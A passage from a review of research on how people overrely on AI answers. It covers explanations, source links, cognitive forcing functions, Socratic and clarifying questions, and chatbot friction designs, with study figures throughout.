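A diagram can also make it easier to find a faulty step. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 204 people an AI's reasoning either as organised text or as a diagram linking premises to conclusions. Participants answered each question, studied the reasoning, and could then change their answer. On hard logic puzzles, people who saw the diagram followed wrong reasoning about 20 percentage points less often. The diagram made no difference on easy puzzles, much as the highlighted path made none in small mazes.

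On puzzles about visual patterns, people rejected correct reasoning 18.6 percentage points more often with the diagram than with text, and corrected the AI's errors 23.3 points less often. A step in a logic puzzle is a sentence, so a reader can compare it directly with the puzzle. To check a step about a picture, the reader had to translate the diagram's words back into shapes. Participants asked for markings on the picture itself.

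Users found the less effective format more satisfying in both kinds of puzzle: text for logic puzzles and the diagram for visual ones. Ratings were misleading in the exam experiment too. When people said the model's full reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer, they judged 86.7% of its answers to be correct, but only 55.8% of their judgments were right. A designer who chose an explanation by user preference could easily pick one that makes overreliance worse.

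On logic puzzles, the diagram also seemed to help mainly people who scored high on Need for Cognition. Across both kinds of puzzle, high scorers' overreliance fell more with the diagram, but their underreliance also rose more.

### Putting the evidence within reach

Sources reduced overreliance in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may account for only part of this gap. Those who clicked still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time in these cases, even though the sources were mostly accurate. Poor sources could do harm, because citations can raise trust even when they give a claim little support, as Biswas and Lin note.

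Adding an explanation to the sources weakened their effect on overreliance, but it also led people to accept more right answers. Whether a product should show both depends on how often its AI is wrong. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would be more accurate with sources alone only when the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would get 69.2% of questions right with sources alone, 74.2% with both, and 90% by accepting every answer.

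People look at evidence much more often when it is on the same page. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open two documents with a click, without leaving the task. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants who saw written explanations opened fewer documents than those who saw none, but they were not significantly more likely to use a wrong prediction. Participants used 39.5% of wrong predictions when an explanation justified the verdict, 32.1% when it described the AI's uncertainty, and 35.5% when there was no explanation.

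This suggests that explanations do less harm when the evidence is easy to reach. But everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Rejecting a prediction was also easy, because participants who chose more research didn't have to do it.

Showing evidence doesn't always change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that breaks an AI's answers about research papers into claims and sets them beside the evidence. The study's 26 participants trusted the AI less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less. Several edited little because they were short of time. The study could also have been too small to detect a real reduction in reliance.

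### Will people use an explanation to check?

A designer can test before launch whether an explanation makes answers easy enough to check. The test needs a few dozen real answers from the product, about half of them wrong, each with the explanation users would see. One group of users sees the explanations and judges whether the answers are right, a second judges the answers without explanations, and a third does the task with no AI. The designer times all three groups.

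The explanation passes if the first group catches clearly more errors than the second without rejecting more right answers, and takes much less time than the third. If the first group accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, the explanation is persuading people without helping them check. The written reasoning in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would fail on the time criterion alone.

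The designer then has to compare the time a check takes with the time it saves. Suppose a tool tells office staff the notice period in each supplier contract. It is wrong 5% of the time, and each error takes an hour to fix. If users catch 80% of the errors when they check, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average (0.05 × 0.8 × 60). A paragraph explaining how the tool interpreted the contract won't lead to many checks if verifying it means reading the contract for 20 minutes. A link that opens the contract at the right clause takes perhaps 20 seconds to use, so checking saves time on average.

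The time saved by catching an error has to be the user's own. If another department spends an hour correcting the error, the person using the tool gains little from even a 20-second check, and a clearer explanation won't change that.

The wrong answers should be the product's own mistakes, because invented ones may be easier to spot. For example, people could use the link to the clause to catch a misread number, but not a later amendment that changed the notice period. People in this test also know they are supposed to look for errors, so the designer still needs a randomised trial to learn whether they check during ordinary work.

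## Making people decide, wait or reflect before accepting an AI answer

When an explanation doesn't make an AI answer easy to check, a designer can still use a cognitive forcing function to make people think before accepting the answer. Later studies of this approach mostly build on an experiment Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021.

### The nutrition experiment

For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and swap it for a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They made both choices from lists of about ten items, so a random guess would find the right ingredient 10% of the time and the best swap 1% of the time.

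In 75% of the meals, a simulated AI recognised the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most, which never had many. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four replacements, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. People could notice the omission by comparing the listed ingredients with the photograph.

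Three designs used forcing functions:

- **On demand.** People saw the AI's suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. Unrequested advice can provoke resistance, and the researchers expected people to pay more attention to advice they had asked for.
- **Decide first.** People made the swap alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. This was meant to stop them from anchoring on the AI's choice.
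- **Wait.** A message said that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds. The researchers hoped that people would form their own guess in the meantime.

Two plain designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In a sixth condition, people had no AI. The study recruited 199 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each completed two blocks of 13 meals, with a different design in each block. The first meal in each block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

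| | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best swap, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made the best swap, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% and more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient. But people without AI found it far more often on the same meals, so forcing functions reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

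Across all meals, forcing functions did not significantly change accuracy. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and about 67% with a forcing function. That difference would cancel most of the gain. Someone who copied the AI every time would have found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, well above the average for either group.

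The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Only about 44 people contributed results for each design, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

### Did people dislike the designs that worked?

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings only weakly support this. When people rated on a five-point scale whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs averaged 3.62 and the plain designs 3.78. For trust, the averages were 3.72 and 3.91. Neither difference was statistically significant. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but no more difficult, and liked them better than working without AI.

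The stronger evidence for the trade-off is a set of correlations in which people who liked or trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. Friction could produce this pattern by making people both more careful and more annoyed. But people who are more trusting may also accept more advice whatever the design, in which case the correlations would be weak evidence about friction.

These participants were also paid to finish and had no other tool to switch to. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that doctors and lawyers may put up with friction when the stakes are high, while consumers will usually abandon a system that demands mental effort. If Riva is right, friction that slightly lowered ratings in a paid 15-minute study could greatly reduce use outside it.

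### Who gained most

The researchers also worried that forcing functions might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking. They split participants at the median score on a four-question version of the Need for Cognition scale and compared how the two halves did on the meals where the AI was wrong.

| AI wrong | High scorers, plain | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, plain | Low scorers, forcing |
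|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Made the best swap | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

High scorers, but not low scorers, showed a significant drop in overreliance and a significant improvement in the best swap. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing functions could widen the gap between the two groups, since high scorers already did better on the task overall.

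The table supports a more cautious reading. Low scorers improved almost as much as high scorers at finding the right ingredient, and both improvements were significant. Overreliance fell by 20 percentage points among high scorers and 13 among low scorers, but each of the four averages has a standard error of five or six points, so the difference could easily be chance. The paper tests each half separately but reports no test of whether the two responded differently.

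Low scorers also followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than high scorers did, but they weren't catching more errors. With plain explanations, 38% of their answers on these meals were mistakes of their own, compared with 16% for high scorers.

High scorers seemed to gain most from the forcing designs, but they trusted and liked them significantly less than the plain ones. Low scorers rated the two about the same.

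### Later experiments

Later studies have often found the same fall in overreliance without a gain in accuracy, and some have found no benefit at all. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard LSAT reasoning questions and two photographs of jars, one of chickpeas and one of jellybeans, whose contents they had to estimate. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. Since even the comparison group decided before seeing the advice, the experiment tested whether further measures would help.

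One group also saw a disclaimer urging them to verify the advice, a second saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, and a third got an "implicit answer", which guided them towards a conclusion without stating it. These additions generally made people rely less on both bad and good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to tell the two apart, and only on the LSAT questions. The implicit answer helped people stick to their own correct judgments, but they took significantly longer. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly.

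*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) studied people writing answers rather than choosing them. Thirty-four employees of a large company each answered eight personnel questions, using a reference document and an AI draft. Four of the drafts contained claims that the document didn't support. Some employees had to write their own reply before seeing the draft, some had to read the document first, and others saw passages of the document highlighted according to how closely they matched the draft. Each employee had their assigned step or highlighting on only half of the tasks.

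Wrong drafts led to worse replies, and none of the three steps significantly reduced the damage. But there was little overreliance to reduce, since employees used text from only about 13% of the wrong drafts, compared with 92% of the right ones. The experiment also had so few participants that it could have missed a useful effect.

The replies show how deciding first can fail when the task is writing. A writer can keep their own answer and add the AI's, whereas a person choosing an ingredient has to drop one answer to adopt another. One AI draft wrongly told an employee that they could use a company credit card to pay for a hotel on a personal trip. A participant kept that sentence and added the correct rule, to use a personal card. Another participant first wrote that they did not have the information requested, then saw the AI's unsupported answer and submitted a version of it.

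Leaving gaps in an explanation is another way to make people think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, in which people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If an explanation makes errors easy to find, removing part of it mostly makes checking harder.

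*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decision-making, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make people more likely to defer to automated advice. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

These experiments changed both the task and the type of friction, so none of them directly tests whether the 2021 result holds up. Friction has reduced overreliance often enough that designers can expect it to do so when people choose between answers they can judge for themselves. Overall accuracy has improved much less often.

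### Asking questions about an AI's plan

The three 2021 designs gave people a reason or an opportunity to think, but no guidance on what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that direct attention to particular weaknesses. They studied a newer kind of output, in which an AI lists the steps it will take before producing a long draft. The draft can read well even if an error in the plan has spoiled it.

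In the main experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. After a short warm-up, they worked on an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, a set of council minutes and a news summary. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: an incorrect step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error. Participants first rated how ready the work was, then answered the questions for their group, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance when participants wrote feedback accepting work that contained a planted error.

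- **Assumption questions** asked people to choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted. They could pick from suggested answers or write their own.
- **What-if questions** asked people to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both** sets of questions, one after the other, went to a third group.
- **Neither** set went to a fourth group, who just clicked "Proceed".

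Overreliance was lowest with the assumption questions and highest with the what-if questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumption questions worked best but that users found the what-if questions more helpful. The evidence for both claims is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

The difference in overreliance between the two kinds of question was statistically significant, but neither kind differed significantly from "Proceed". This is a reason to choose assumption questions over what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that they are better than asking nothing. Every group had to rate the work and write feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback, so even people who clicked "Proceed" were reviewing more carefully than most users would.

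Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between assumption and what-if questions. People rated the combination as significantly more helpful than either set alone, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried both kinds of question and no questions, six preferred the assumption questions and four preferred the what-if questions. A designer who followed the survey ratings would ask both sets and give users more work for no clear benefit.

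An analysis in the paper's appendix appears to contradict the main result. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it estimates accuracy at 33% with assumption questions, 52% with no questions and 58% with what-if questions. The researchers most likely reversed the coding of right and wrong judgments, because the order of the four groups is the exact opposite of that in the main results, and the tasks with planted errors also switch from harder to easier. The paper does not mention a reversal and presents the two analyses as consistent, so designers should treat the ranking as provisional.

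Even if the ranking is correct, the reason for it is unclear. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that finding an assumption is well suited to reviewing a plan, while a what-if question requires people to imagine a change and follow its effects through every later step. An assumption question helped one interviewee notice that the AI had relied on information that wasn't in the source material. Another complained that the what-if question interrupted their thinking.

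But the assumption questions were also more specific than the what-if questions. GPT-4o wrote the suggested assumptions separately for each step of each plan, while the what-if questions followed a template. People who got the assumption questions therefore saw extra information about the plan, which may have made its errors easier to find. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally specific assumption and what-if questions.

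### Before or after the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice protects them from anchoring on that advice. It also lets the tool interrupt users only when their answer doesn't match the AI's, and show them where the two differ. This check misses cases where the user and the AI make the same mistake.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can mean doing the whole job. Picking an ingredient takes seconds, but drafting a reply takes minutes, and one employee in the study by Ashktorab's team objected that editing a draft is easier than starting from nothing. For long documents, a designer could ask users for something smaller, such as the two facts the reply must contain, which they could then check the AI's draft against. None of these experiments tried this.

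An AI can also respond to the user's reasoning instead of offering its own answer. *AI help me think but for myself* compares the two approaches in an investment task. People made slightly better decisions when the AI built on reasons they had already given. The AI's recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more new ideas. Asking for the user's reasons first may therefore suit someone who already has a view better than someone who doesn't know where to begin.

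Questions after the advice, like those in the study by Ghosh's team, ask people to review the work rather than produce it. They suit plans and long drafts, where the user may have no answer of their own to commit to. But by then the user has seen the AI's version and may find it hard to imagine a different one.

### Every time or only sometimes

Suppose an assistant gives a worker 100 answers a day, 10 of them wrong. A 30-second wait before every answer adds up to 50 minutes. If the wait reduces overreliance by 16 percentage points, the average effect in the 2021 experiment, the worker accepts 1.6 fewer wrong answers a day, or one fewer for about every 31 minutes of waiting.

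Now suppose the assistant makes the worker wait only for the 20 answers with the lowest confidence scores, and these include 6 of the 10 errors. The waiting falls to 10 minutes a day. The worker accepts about one fewer wrong answer a day, rather than 1.6 fewer, but each minute of waiting stops the worker from accepting three times as many wrong answers as before.

Buçinca et al. and Ashktorab et al. both recommend this kind of selective friction. It works only if the AI's confidence is a good predictor of whether it is right. If the AI is often confidently wrong, many of its errors will appear without a pause, and users may take the absence of a pause as a sign that an answer is safe.

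Occasional friction might also make people less careful when it is absent. In the study by Ashktorab's team, employees who sometimes had to start by writing their own reply used the AI's text in 61% of the tasks without that step, compared with 42% for employees in the highlighting group when they had no highlighting. The researchers suggest that people were compensating for the earlier effort by relying more on the AI. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the two groups were small and made up of different people. A product team could test for this effect by planting a few known errors in answers shown without friction.

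The opposite risk is that people get used to friction they meet every time. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mainly tested forcing functions within single sessions. A question that makes someone think on the first day may get an automatic reply by the thirtieth, which a single-session experiment can't detect.

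### How strict to be

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, a button that people could ignore did not perform significantly worse than a compulsory wait or a compulsory first answer, although the researchers had expected stricter designs to make people think harder. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the disclaimer required the least of users and was the only addition that improved their judgment of the advice. Ghosh and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a second set of questions to the first.

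This is a reason to begin with the lightest design and make it stricter only if a trial shows that people still accept too many wrong answers. It does not prove that light friction works as well as strict friction. The "on demand" design depends on people being willing to start without the AI, because someone who clicks the button immediately on every meal gets the plain explanation with one extra click.

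### Does the benefit reach people who need it most?

The evidence on Need for Cognition is mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also reports that high scorers benefited more from explanations. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, found no significant difference between high and low scorers in accuracy or mental workload, though they tested explanations rather than forcing functions. In the study of AI-written plans, the statistical model did not improve significantly when the effect of the questions was allowed to vary with people's thinking styles and experience of AI.

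Experience may matter more than how much people enjoy thinking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Wrong suggestions made everyone less accurate, especially the least experienced, who rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

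Whether forcing functions would protect those beginners depends on what they could do without AI. Recording a rating first may help a trainee who can read the scan correctly but defers to the AI to stick to their own judgment. A trainee who can't read the scan learns nothing from answering first or waiting 30 seconds, and may need teaching or a second reader. A short test without AI would show which problem a group of users has.

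Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter friction for people low in Need for Cognition, who did not seem to mind it. But their experiment doesn't show that stricter friction would help this group more. They also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because they repeatedly chose ingredients that were not on the plate. Some of them may have been the people least willing to think.

A tool could instead adapt to how a person behaves, which doesn't require a personality questionnaire. Communications of the ACM describes a later system from the same Harvard group that used probe questions to estimate how heavily each user would rely on the AI, then intervened more with those who relied on it most, so that the friction was directed at observed overreliance.

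Testing whether friction helps beginners as much as experts requires a larger trial than measuring its average effect. If the two groups are equal in size, detecting a difference in benefit between them as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants.

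## Having the AI ask questions instead of giving answers

The review questions in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues appeared once, after the AI had finished its work. A Socratic assistant can instead fit each question to what the user has just written, and keep asking. Designers hope this helps people reach a sound answer and also makes them better at reasoning on their own, but most studies test only whether people reach a sound answer.

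### How a Socratic assistant works

Most Socratic assistants are ordinary language models with a special system instruction, which the developer writes and the model receives before the user's first message. Telling a model to ask questions instead of giving answers does not ensure that the questions are good. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) compares a purpose-built Socratic tutor with plainly prompted models. A second language model judged the dialogues on eight quality checks, which did not measure what anyone learned. In lessons on hasty generalisation, an average of 86.0% of the tutor's dialogues passed each check, compared with 48.5% for the most plainly prompted model.

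The model usually has to find a fault before it can ask a useful question. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, built an assistant for people writing their own maths problems. GPT-4o first assessed how accurate and clear each problem was and how much thinking it required, without showing the user this assessment. If the problem was inaccurate or unclear, the model asked about that. Otherwise it asked about making the problem more demanding. It had to ask exactly two questions, in at most 100 words, without solving or rewriting the problem.

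*Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a web-reading tool that first flags a fallacy, then prompts the model a second time with the text, the suspect passage and the name of the fallacy. This second prompt tells the model to return eight questions for evaluating the passage and three search queries for checking it. The queries are useful because questions can't supply facts the reader doesn't have.

A fixed list of questions avoids the risk of a wrong diagnosis. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) mentions a mobile app, based on Carl Sagan's "Baloney Detection Kit", that asks about the quality of the evidence, other possible claims and fallacies in the argument. But a fixed list can't direct attention to the weakest step in a particular argument, and the app's developers did not test whether it improved critical thinking.

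In a longer conversation, the user's reply should determine the next question. If the user is right but gives no reason, the assistant can ask for one. If the user is wrong, it can ask about a smaller step. If the user gives a sound reason, it should stop asking questions.

The designer also has to decide when the assistant should stop asking questions and give the answer. Some assistants, such as the chatbot Elenchus, only ask questions. Education researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma, and Sharmin and colleagues cite evidence that learners can benefit from seeing worked steps first and doing more themselves later. A reasonable starting rule is to state any fact the user can't work out, such as that bromide is toxic, and to give the answer if two smaller questions on the same point haven't helped. The limit of two is a guess that a designer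 would need to test with users.

### One flawed argument, three replies

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces a test item containing the argument that government action can't achieve equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. An assistant could reply in any of these three ways. The first two replies are invented, and the third paraphrases the question in the test.

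| Form | Reply | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | This argument is invalid. | Decide whether to believe the verdict |
| Explanation | This argument is invalid because the failure of one law doesn't show that every government action would fail. | Check whether the reason is a good one |
| Question | If one British law didn't bring equality of opportunity, must every other government action fail too? | Answer, then work out what the answer means for the argument |

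The explanation and the question contain the same idea, that one case can't support such a general conclusion, but the question leaves the last step to the user.

The argument also has a false premise, which none of these replies addresses. The bill became the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. Someone could answer the question perfectly and still believe that Britain had repealed the law. A Socratic assistant would need to ask a second question about the evidence, such as how the user could check whether the repeal happened.

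### The first test of questions against explanations

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got ordinary causal explanations from an AI, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question. People identified flawed statements significantly more accurately with questions than with explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, gives the number of participants as 210 and reports that questions also increased people's desire to check other sources.

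Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you!* gives figures for one item, an argument that violent video games cause aggression, based on a player who stabbed someone after losing a match. About half the participants judged the argument sound when they read it as a statement, while 70% spotted the fallacy when they got a question. That suggests a gain of about 20 percentage points, but the figures come from a brief secondhand summary of a single item, which may have been chosen because the effect was large.

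The AI in this experiment was always correct, so the errors people made with explanations came from rejecting good advice, which is underreliance. The questions seem to have helped people accept a valid criticism they would otherwise have resisted, which is plausible when the subject is politically divisive. Microsoft recommends the technique as a way to reduce overreliance, but this experiment couldn't test that because the AI never gave a wrong answer. Microsoft also warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users.

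Explanations may also have improved since 2023. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with LSAT questions and a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones. With an explanation written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and people's overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. They still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors, but the experiment didn't test asking people questions instead, so a designer can't assume that would have worked better.

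### Questions took longer and improved the work less

Sharmin and colleagues compared their Socratic assistant with one that gave direct help. Twenty graduate students in computing wrote problems based on two everyday situations, a party where nine friends shake hands and a coffee shop where a cashier makes change. Each student wrote and revised three problems with each assistant. For every problem, the direct assistant offered two rewritten versions, and the Socratic assistant asked two questions. Students couldn't edit their problem while they read the feedback.

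A researcher who didn't know which assistant a student had used scored each problem from 0 to 8, before and after revision.

| | Socratic questions | Direct help |
|---|---|---|
| Quality before revision | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| Quality after revision | 2.72 | 4.08 |
| Average gain | 0.72 | 1.95 |
| Rating for practicality | 4.76 | 5.51 |

Students took about 2.03 times as long to revise their problems when the assistant asked Socratic questions as when it gave direct help. Fourteen of the 20 students improved their problems more with direct help, five more with questions, and one equally with both. Direct help led to significantly larger gains in clarity and novelty, but not in mathematical accuracy or in how much thinking the problems required. Students did not rate the Socratic assistant as significantly more demanding to use.

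Direct help clearly improved the problems more within a few minutes. But students could copy or adapt the model's rewritten versions, so the scores partly measure GPT-4o's writing. The students did not later write problems without AI, so the experiment can't show which kind of help taught them more. It also had no group that revised without help, so some of the small gain under questioning may have come from having a second try.

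The extra time doesn't prove that students thought more, because students also take longer when they are stuck. One student did report that the questions "made me think more".

Other studies have found similar drawbacks. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), which compared ways for an AI to phrase its evaluation of a claim, people took 18.3 seconds longer with Socratic questioning than with a pattern called "Oracle". They particularly disliked the patterns that asked them questions. When asked which patterns had made them reflect most, they named both Socratic questioning and Oracle. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of high-stakes decisions, found that AI-generated questions did not reliably make users more satisfied or significantly change how reliable they thought the system was.

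### Better answers with the AI, no better without it

Questioning might still be worth the time if it taught people to manage without the AI. A month-long experiment on fake news shows why a designer has to measure that learning separately. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 67 people who took part in three sessions, at the start and after two and four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, and judged them again. They then judged new items without the chatbot.

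The chatbot's main task was to persuade people of the right answer, using evidence from web searches. Across the sessions, people's accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the conversation than before it. But their accuracy on new items they judged without help was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

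The fall is limited evidence that people lost skill. People also judged items alone at the start of each session, before using the chatbot that day, and their accuracy on those was 6.8 points lower by week four, a difference that could be due to chance. Tiredness after a long conversation, or short-term dependence on the chatbot, could explain why they did worse at the end of a session. The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or harder items in later sessions could have contributed.

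The experiment gives stronger reason to doubt that the conversations taught people much. People who had discussed evidence in two earlier sessions were no better at judging headlines when they returned, though many believed they had improved. Rani and colleagues classed 27% of participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and came to trust the AI, and some of them credited it with teaching them to tell true information from false.

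The chatbot argued for an answer, so the result doesn't show that Socratic prompting fails to teach. To look for signs that it might work, Rani and colleagues used a language model to label conversations by strategy. Guiding questions correlated with lower accuracy on fake news during the conversation (−0.18) but higher accuracy on new fake items afterwards (0.29), as an advocate of Socratic teaching would hope.

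This evidence is also fragile. The first correlation is small, and the second was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047) in an analysis of 21 strategies. Guiding questions were present in 40 of what appear to be 48 cases, leaving about eight without them for comparison. The questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with people's accuracy before they talked to the AI. Rani and colleagues suggest that this reflects learning over the month, but people who were already good at spotting fakes may have had conversations with more guiding questions.

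To find out whether questions build skill, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions, one that tries to persuade them, or no chatbot, and then give everyone the same test without AI help.

### Clarifying questions can make people less careful

Many assistants now ask clarifying questions, which collect information that the model needs, such as a budget or a preference. Reasoning questions instead make users examine a claim or their own thinking. In the bromide case, the chatbot could have asked the man what he wanted the salt substitute for, a clarifying question that could have improved its answer. It could also have asked how he would check that a compound is safe to eat, a reasoning question that could have helped him notice a bad answer.

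Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how clarifying questions affect users. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half got it immediately. Each decision had three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen. Of the three recommendations, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one.

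For example, a user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether they preferred to fit it themselves. It then recommended a lock that matched their preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
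| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they did not report significantly more trust in the assistant. They were most likely to miss errors on the topics it had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on one of those topics and 43% of those with an error elsewhere, which is close to the 39% for people who got no questions.

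Being asked about a topic may make it feel settled. But the recommendation also matched the preference each person had just expressed, and that match alone could make it more appealing. Zheng and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations, because real assistants both ask questions and match their recommendations to the answers.

Clarifying questions can still be worthwhile. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and people behave as they did here, the questions would lead users to accept 12 more correct recommendations and about three more wrong ones out of every 100. Some people who turn down a correct recommendation prefer another option, so the 12 aren't all errors avoided. The harm from accepting three more wrong medical recommendations could also easily outweigh the benefit of accepting 12 more correct hotel recommendations. But this comparison leaves out that clarifying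 questions improve the answer itself when the model lacks information.

Designers can tell the two kinds of question apart by checking how the reply is used. If the model only uses it to produce the next answer, the question is not a safeguard against overreliance. Zheng and colleagues suggest following the recommendation with a question that asks users to compare it with their requirements. For the smart lock, this could be "When will the lock arrive, and when do you need it installed?" They did not test whether such a question restores the care that users had lost.

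### When the questions themselves are the problem

A question can give away the AI's judgment. The question about the Equality Bill has only one sensible answer, so users can agree with the AI's view without examining the argument. If the tool asks questions only about passages it has flagged, as the tool in *Iffy-Or-Not* does, users may also learn to take any question as a sign that the passage is flawed.

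This matters less if the aim is a better decision now, since a leading question that exposes a real fault helps with that. Someone learning to find faults needs less direction. The assistant could ask about sound arguments too, in the same wording, or ask something more open, such as what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. Open questions are harder to answer, so beginners may need leading ones first.

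Questions also waste time when users already know the answer. For someone who checks 20 claims a day, an extra 18.3 seconds each would add up to about six minutes. An assistant can reduce this delay by reading the user's reasoning first and asking only about steps that are missing or doubtful. When users have no way of knowing the answer, the assistant should state the missing fact and ask what follows from it.

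Socratic prompting is hardest to defend when the model is wrong, because it may ask nothing about a serious error or use a question to talk the user out of a sound argument. Defenders can reply that a question at least gives the user no false conclusion to copy and leaves them free to answer that the argument holds. This protects people who can judge the argument themselves, but those who rely on the AI because they can't may take the question as a correction.

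The main experiments can't show how often this happens. Danry and colleagues used an AI that was always correct, and Rani and colleagues dropped six of their 55 news items because their system had misclassified them. Ghosh and colleagues did plant errors, but their questions were meant to expose the AI's mistakes rather than repeat them. A designer can test the risk by planting misleading questions, just as researchers plant wrong answers. The designer would include some that point to a fault that isn't there, and record how many sound arguments people then reject.

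## Choosing which step of a chatbot exchange to make harder

A Socratic assistant adds friction to the chatbot's reply, but a designer could also make other steps harder, such as writing the request, opening the answer, reading it, or copying or reworking it. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared friction at several of these steps, using the same people and the same kind of task.

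### Three mechanisms and six designs

Chen and Gero collected 73 friction designs from 24 recent papers on social media, phone use, writing, programming and other subjects. Most designs made users contribute something, restricted their access to content, or changed the form of what the system showed them. The researchers then built two chatbots for each of these mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Design | How it works |
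|---|---|---|
| Make the user contribute | Long prompt | The user must write at least 20 words, and the reply is about half as long as the prompt at most |
| Make the user contribute | Draft first | The user writes a tentative answer, then the chatbot comments on it and adds ideas |
| Restrict access to the answer | Hold keys | The reply stays blurred unless the user holds down 1, 2, 9 and 0 together |
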